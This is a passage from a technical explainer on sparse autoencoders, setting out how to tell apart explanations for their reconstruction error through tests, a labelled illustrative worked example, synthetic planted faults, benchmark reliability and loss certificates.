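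It did less well on Llama 3.1 8B, where Bhalla and colleagues found that it explained only about 62% of the variance. One reason may be that the clusters in Hindupur and colleagues' tests never occurred together, whereas language model activations contain many features at once. Bhalla and colleagues proved that learned points that cover sums of two manifolds generally do not lie on either manifold alone. For example, a point might stand for "Tuesday and 20 degrees", and the SAE would need another for "Tuesday and 30 degrees".

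### Testing for curved features

The most direct test measures the reconstruction error along a known manifold. A researcher could take prompts that differ only in the temperature they mention, find the subspace in which the activations vary, and plot the SAE's squared error in that subspace against the temperature. If single latents each cover a section of the manifold, the error should be close to zero where a latent's direction matches the activation's and highest halfway between two latents. For a circle with eight evenly spaced latents, the squared error would peak at 0.15 of the squared radius. Allowing more active latents should flatten the peaks. Neither an absent feature nor uniform shrinkage would cause such regular peaks.

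The prompts should include values that the model plausibly represents as intermediate. Averages of two activations are not a safe substitute, because the model may never produce them, and a large reconstruction error on such an average would not be evidence about errors on the model's normal activations.

Another test is whether latents have close neighbours in decoder direction, as each should if many latents tile a manifold with few dimensions. Michaud and colleagues found few extremely close pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined further, with about 262,000 latents, all of these neighbours were dead. Many of the surviving latents responded to single digits or letters. The SAE may have begun to tile a manifold during training and then dropped the redundant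 latents, though the researchers do not have a firm explanation.

This is evidence against heavy tiling of circles, but not against heavy tiling of higher-dimensional manifolds. Latents spaced evenly around a circle have a neighbour with cosine similarity above 0.97 only if there are more than 25 of them. In eight dimensions, 240 directions can all be at least 60° apart, with cosine similarities of at most 0.5. Close neighbours can also be duplicates, as Michaud and colleagues suspect for some of the many close pairs they found in Inception-v1, an image model.

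If latents on a common manifold crowd out rare features, their number should keep growing as the SAE gets wider. If the SAE has learned a basis instead, the number should level off at about twice the number of dimensions. One could count the latents by recording which are active on prompts that cover the whole manifold, but the result depends on how often a latent must be active to be counted. In their artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues counted latents that were active on at least 10% of a manifold's points. That cutoff would miss 16 evenly spaced latents that are active one at a time, because each covers only about 6% of the points. A growing count also isn't enough to show crowding out, because absorption can add latents for specific values too. The extra latents are crowding out rare features only if wider SAEs also find fewer new features than their added width would allow.

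## How can the explanations be told apart on a single autoencoder?

No single test identifies the cause of an SAE's errors, because almost every change that lowers the error is consistent with several explanations. A series of tests can rule out some explanations and assign part of the error to others. How much is assigned to each depends on the order of the tests, because they affect one another. Nobody appears to have run the whole series on one SAE.

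### What each explanation predicts

Four of the changes in the table require training a new SAE. The other two, refitting the strengths and using a stronger encoder, keep the trained dictionary and the number of active latents the same. When the leading principal components are removed, the error is measured only in the remaining directions.

| Explanation | More width, same L0 | Higher L0, same width | Refitted strengths | Stronger encoder | Leading components removed | Training on one subject |
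|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rare features | Falls where those features occur, since they gain latents | Stays: there is no latent to activate | Stays: there is no latent to adjust | Stays: there is no direction to choose | Stays: rare features add little to these components | Moves: falls on that subject, rises on others |
| Shrinkage | Stays: the penalty is the same | Falls: a weaker penalty shrinks less | Falls, and strengths rise | Falls: the search has no penalty | Stays: the penalty is the same | Stays: the penalty is the same |
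| Mixed features | Falls if the dictionary was too narrow, otherwise stays | Falls, and mixed directions separate | Falls slightly: one strength cannot fit two features | Falls slightly: the directions stay mixed | Stays: the limit on latents remains | Moves to texts that combine features in unusual proportions |
| Weak encoder | Stays or rises: more latents resemble each other | Falls: extra latents correct mistakes | Falls partly: wrongly chosen latents remain | Falls | Stays: features still interfere | May fall: fewer features interfere |
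| Dense components | Stays: they need active latents, not new ones | Falls, but slowly if they have many dimensions | Stays: too few latents are active | Stays: too few latents are active | Falls if they were using up latents, otherwise stays | Stays: signals such as position remain |
| Curved features | Falls: latents lie closer together | Falls: neighbouring latents combine | Stays: the direction is wrong | Stays: no better direction exists | Stays, unless the curve lies in these components | Falls if the subject covers only part of the curve |

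Raising L0 lowers the error in five of the six rows, so a drop in error after raising it is weak evidence for any one of those explanations. Refitting the strengths is a more specific test, because only shrinkage should make them rise consistently. Widening the dictionary should lower the error on tokens with a rare concept if rare features are missing, and halfway between the directions of existing latents if features are curved.

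The table has no row for the seventh explanation, an unsuitable comparison, because that explanation concerns how much harm an error does rather than its size.

### An order of testing

The first three steps need only the trained SAE and a sample of activations. The others require retraining, and the later ones are harder to interpret.

1. Choose the metric and the noise baseline. FVU should exclude the dominant direction (PC1), and researchers should calculate it on activations scaled as they were in training. For one of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on the normalized activations that the SAE was trained on. Leaving out the first token is not always enough. In Qwen 2.5 7B, PC1 still held 99.7% of the variance without it. To judge harm, the baseline should be noise made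 from differences between real activations.
2. Refit the strengths, and record whether they rise on average as well as how far the error falls.
3. Search for a better code with the same dictionary and the same number of active latents.
4. Remove PC1, retrain with one fewer active latent, and add PC1 back. As a control, do the same with a random direction. In a vision model, Delisle and Tan got an FVU outside PC1 of 0.333 after removing PC1 and 0.344 after removing a random direction, compared with 0.343 for the ordinary SAE.
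5. Widen the dictionary at the same L0, with enough extra data to train the new latents. Even structureless data gives a small improvement. Shi and colleagues report that in OpenAI's experiments, error fell roughly as width^(−0.04) on Gaussian noise and width^(−0.26) on GPT-2 activations. With eight times as many latents, that is a fall of 8% compared with 42%.
6. Raise L0 at the new width and compare the decoder directions before and after.
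7. Train on one subject. This is cheap but changes the frequencies of features, their correlations and the format of the text all at once, so it is best for confirming that rare features were missing.

### A worked example

The SAE in this example and its numbers are invented. The SAE uses ReLU and an L1 penalty, and has 16,384 latents, an L0 of 60 and a total FVU of 0.12. PC1 holds half the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, so the FVU outside PC1 is 0.12/(1 − 0.5) = 0.24.

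Replacing the activation with the SAE's output gives a KL divergence of 0.30. Perturbing the activation with isotropic noise the same size as the SAE's error gives 0.10, and perturbing it with differences between real activations gives 0.27. The unsuitable comparison with isotropic noise therefore accounts for 0.17 of the 0.20 gap in KL divergence. This comparison does not explain any of the error's size, which is 0.24.

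| Test (illustrative numbers) | FVU outside PC1 | Fall | What else changes | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.24 | | | |
| Refit strengths | 0.22 | 0.02 | Strengths rise by 6% on average | Shrinkage |
| Search for better codes | 0.21 | 0.01 | The search picks different latents | Weak encoder |
| Remove PC1, L0 of 59 | 0.20 | 0.01 | Removing a random direction has no effect | Dense component |
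| Widen to 131,072 latents, L0 of 59 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 of the fall is on tokens where new latents detect new, rare concepts | Missing rare features (0.03) |
| Raise L0 to 119 | 0.11 | 0.04 | Some directions split in two | No single explanation |

From the fourth row on, each new SAE also uses the search for better codes. Without it, the errors from shrinkage and the weak encoder would return and hide part of the improvement.

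The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is an average over tokens, so the 0.05 drop from widening the autoencoder can be split exactly among groups of tokens. Rare concepts don't account for 0.02 of the drop. That remainder is about as large as the drop the same widening would produce on noise (8% of 0.20, or 0.016), but it could also come from curved features.

The last fall, of 0.04, is harder to attribute to one explanation. The split directions show that some latents had been mixtures. But mixing lowers the error at a given limit, so we can't tell from the number of mixtures how much error they caused. We would also expect a fall if the error came from dense components or curved features. Ma and colleagues' bound on TopK codes implies that when variation is spread over many dimensions, doubling L0 can at most roughly double the share the code captures, and that share may still be small.

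Together, the tests assign 0.07 of the 0.24 to particular explanations and narrow another 0.06 down to a few. The remaining 0.11, nearly half of the total, is unassigned. It could come from features too rare even for the wider dictionary, manifolds with many dimensions, or noise.

### How the tests confound one another

The shares in the example depend on the order of the tests. A search for better codes also sets the strengths without a penalty, so running it first would lower the FVU from 0.24 to 0.21 and leave nothing for refitting to correct. The full 0.03 reduction would then be attributed to the weak encoder and none of it to shrinkage, although the SAE is the same.

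Width and L0 also interact, because a wider dictionary gives the extra active latents more directions to choose from. Suppose the four combinations give these values:

| FVU outside PC1 (illustrative) | L0 of 59 | L0 of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 131,072 latents | 0.15 | 0.11 |

From the same starting point, widening alone removes 0.05 and raising L0 alone removes 0.03, but both together remove 0.09. Widening therefore removes 0.05 if applied first and 0.06 if applied second. Averaging over both orders gives 0.055 for width and 0.035 for L0, which add up to 0.09. However, this average is a convention for dividing the credit and does not measure a separate cause. With five interventions, it would also require testing all 32 combinations.

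Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an SAE design whose latent strengths are normally partly random. With the randomness switched off, its loss is the same as that of a TopK SAE with a penalty on squared strengths. Yet the two trained differently because of five implementation details, which Baker and Li matched in stages. Matching the initial scale of the decoder made the two designs use their latents about equally evenly, but widened the gap in variance explained (0.828 compared with 0.846). The next stage closed 79% of that gap but made their use of latents differ again. Both differences disappeared only after the last stage. Researchers should therefore train every SAE in a comparison with the same code, since a public SAE from another group may differ in details like these.

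Changing an SAE's width can also change its L0, even when the L1 penalty is fixed. In O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the L0 target rose with width, from 20 to about 650, so comparing the narrowest SAE with the widest would wrongly attribute the effect of activating more latents to width. Their comparison with Gemma Scope avoids this problem because it covers a range of L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep L0 comparable by automatically adjusting the penalty during training until the SAE reaches its target L0.

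Removing leading components tests for dense structure, but it can also remove common sparse features. A feature with strength 10 on 5% of tokens has a variance of 10² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75. A signal present on every token with a standard deviation of 2 has a variance of 4, so the sparse feature would be removed first. A trained dense channel can also absorb common sparse features, because each one it carries frees an active latent for something else. Plotting the removed component over many tokens helps distinguish the two. For the sparse feature, 95% of the values would lie close together and the rest far away.

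A stronger encoder can likewise reduce the error by using existing latents to approximate features that the dictionary lacks. The drop in error after a search is therefore an upper limit on the error that correct codes would remove, if the search is good enough to find them.

### Calibrating the tests with planted faults

Researchers can check how specific a test is by running it on artificial activations with a known fault. Engels and colleagues did an early version of this check by adding noise, but their noise was independent of the activation, unlike most of the faults above.

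Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench is a suitable starting point. To generate each activation, it draws one random number per feature, with adjustable correlations between these numbers. A feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how often the feature occurs. The generator then removes any child feature whose parent is absent, draws a strength for each remaining feature, and adds up the features' directions, each scaled by its strength.

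The standard version already combines several faults, because its features outnumber the latents and are correlated and hierarchical. To plant one fault at a time, a researcher would first switch off the correlations and hierarchies and build an SAE with every true direction and the exact strengths. This SAE has no error, so no test should find a fault in it. The faults can then go in separately:

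| Fault | How to plant it |
|---|---|
| Missing rare features | Delete the latents for the rarest features |
| Shrinkage | Subtract the same amount from every active strength |
| Mixed features | Make two features occur together, and replace one of their directions with a mixture |
| Weak encoder | Replace the exact strengths with the best linear readout and a threshold |
| Dense component | Add a signal to every activation, along one direction or many |
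| Curved feature | Replace some features with points on a circle, and give the SAE a few latents for it |

SynthSAEBench has no curved features or dense signals of this kind, so the last two need additions to the generator. Tests of width and L0 retrain the SAE, which erases any fault planted in it by hand. In those tests, the fault has to come from the data or the training settings, such as a dictionary with too few latents.

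A test is unlikely to respond to only one fault, but calibration can measure the overlap. Suppose refitting removes 90% of the planted shrinkage error and 10% of the planted missing-feature error, while widening removes none of the shrinkage error and 80% of the missing-feature error. If refitting a real SAE lowers its FVU by 0.03 and widening it lowers the FVU by 0.04, missing features would account for 0.04/0.8 = 0.05 of the FVU, and shrinkage for (0.03 − 0.1 × 0.05)/0.9 ≈ 0.028. This calculation assumes that the effects add up, which researchers can check by planting two faults together.

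Bal's refitting test showed that the average change in strength can be more informative than the fall in error. A check that compares only directions would miss latents that have the right direction but never activate when their feature is present. In the same small network, Bal found this problem for 2 of 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a degraded one.

Too little training can be mistaken for a fault. Bal trained networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension. When each feature was absent 99% of the time, about 82% of the features seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly.

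A flat error curve does not prove that training is complete. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that reconstruction can appear to have converged while the directions from different training runs are hardly more alike (within 1.5%) than those of random dictionaries.

Models trained on board games are a more realistic test because the board position is known. Shi and colleagues review such an experiment with a model trained on chess moves. The best SAEs scored 0.48 at detecting properties of the board with single latents, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. In the same work, SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on such tests than SAEs with 4,096, although the usual unsupervised scores did not distinguish the two sizes.

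### How reliable are the benchmark scores?

Some of the tests also need evidence about the latents themselves, such as whether new ones detect new concepts. SAEBench offers scores for this, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that many of them are too noisy to compare similar SAEs. Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation:

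| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
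| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is about 3.93 times the unrounded standard deviation and applies to comparing two SAEs with one evaluation each. By this standard, the 0.03 difference between trained and random directions on the concept test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* would be too small to interpret if each score came from a single evaluation.

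The column covers only noise in the evaluation, and training adds more. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance would produce: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of concept detection with 113 datasets, and the editing test. On several other scores, a different variant did best with each of the three seeds.

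A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tested three kinds of score on SynthSAEBench. Concept detection mostly tracked how well the SAEs had learned the true directions. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks that only the classifier for that class becomes less accurate. In its standard setting, it had almost no correlation with the quality of the directions (−0.03). Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and checks whether removing latents removes the bias. On this score, an SAE with perfect directions and strengths ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either targeted probe perturbation or spurious correlation removal.

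Squared error separated SAEs more clearly than any other score, which helps the tests above. In Baker and Li's experiments on a one-layer model, the variance explained differed between training runs by only about 0.001, so a fall of 0.01 would be easy to detect if other models are as consistent. Measuring that variation still takes more than one run. Baker and Li used a permutation test, which shuffles the results of two groups of runs and counts how often chance produces as large a difference. With three runs per group, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With four, it is 2/70, or about 0.03.

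### What can a certificate guarantee?

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a mathematical guarantee in place of a benchmark score. They replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text. With a chosen probability, such as 95%,

model's loss ≤ loss with the SAE + average change in loss + Δη + sampling allowance

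The first two terms on the right come from held-out passages. η is the share of passages that activate latents absent from an earlier calibration sample, and Δ is the range of possible losses, about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. The allowance shrinks as the number of passages grows. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the certificate informative if the limit is below the loss from assigning every token equal probability.

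Informative certificates were obtained for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, though the result for Llama depended strongly on the layer. The limits in the table assume an unlimited number of passages. Guessing gives a loss of 16.97 bits, and the unaltered model gives about 5.29 bits.

| Llama layer | Loss with the SAE | Average change in loss | Lowest possible limit | Same most likely token |
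|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 1% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67% |

At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, no amount of evaluation data would make the certificate informative. Reconstructions at early layers were less accurate, and the layers after them amplified the errors more. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer mattered much less.

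Measuring the model directly gives a tighter limit on its loss than the certificate does (5.50 bits with 10,000 passages, compared with 7.92 through the SAE at layer 30). The certificate's purpose is to show that the reconstruction preserves enough information for a useful limit. This is a low standard, because layer 20 meets it even though the SAE changes the model's most likely token 64% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also state that the certificate does not cover whether individual latents are meaningful.

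A failed certificate also doesn't identify the fault. Missing features, shrinkage and a dense component could each raise the loss by the same amount. The evaluation may contribute to the failure too. It kept only the 64 strongest latents on each token, whatever rule the SAE was trained with, so it would discard some of the latents of an SAE that normally activates more.
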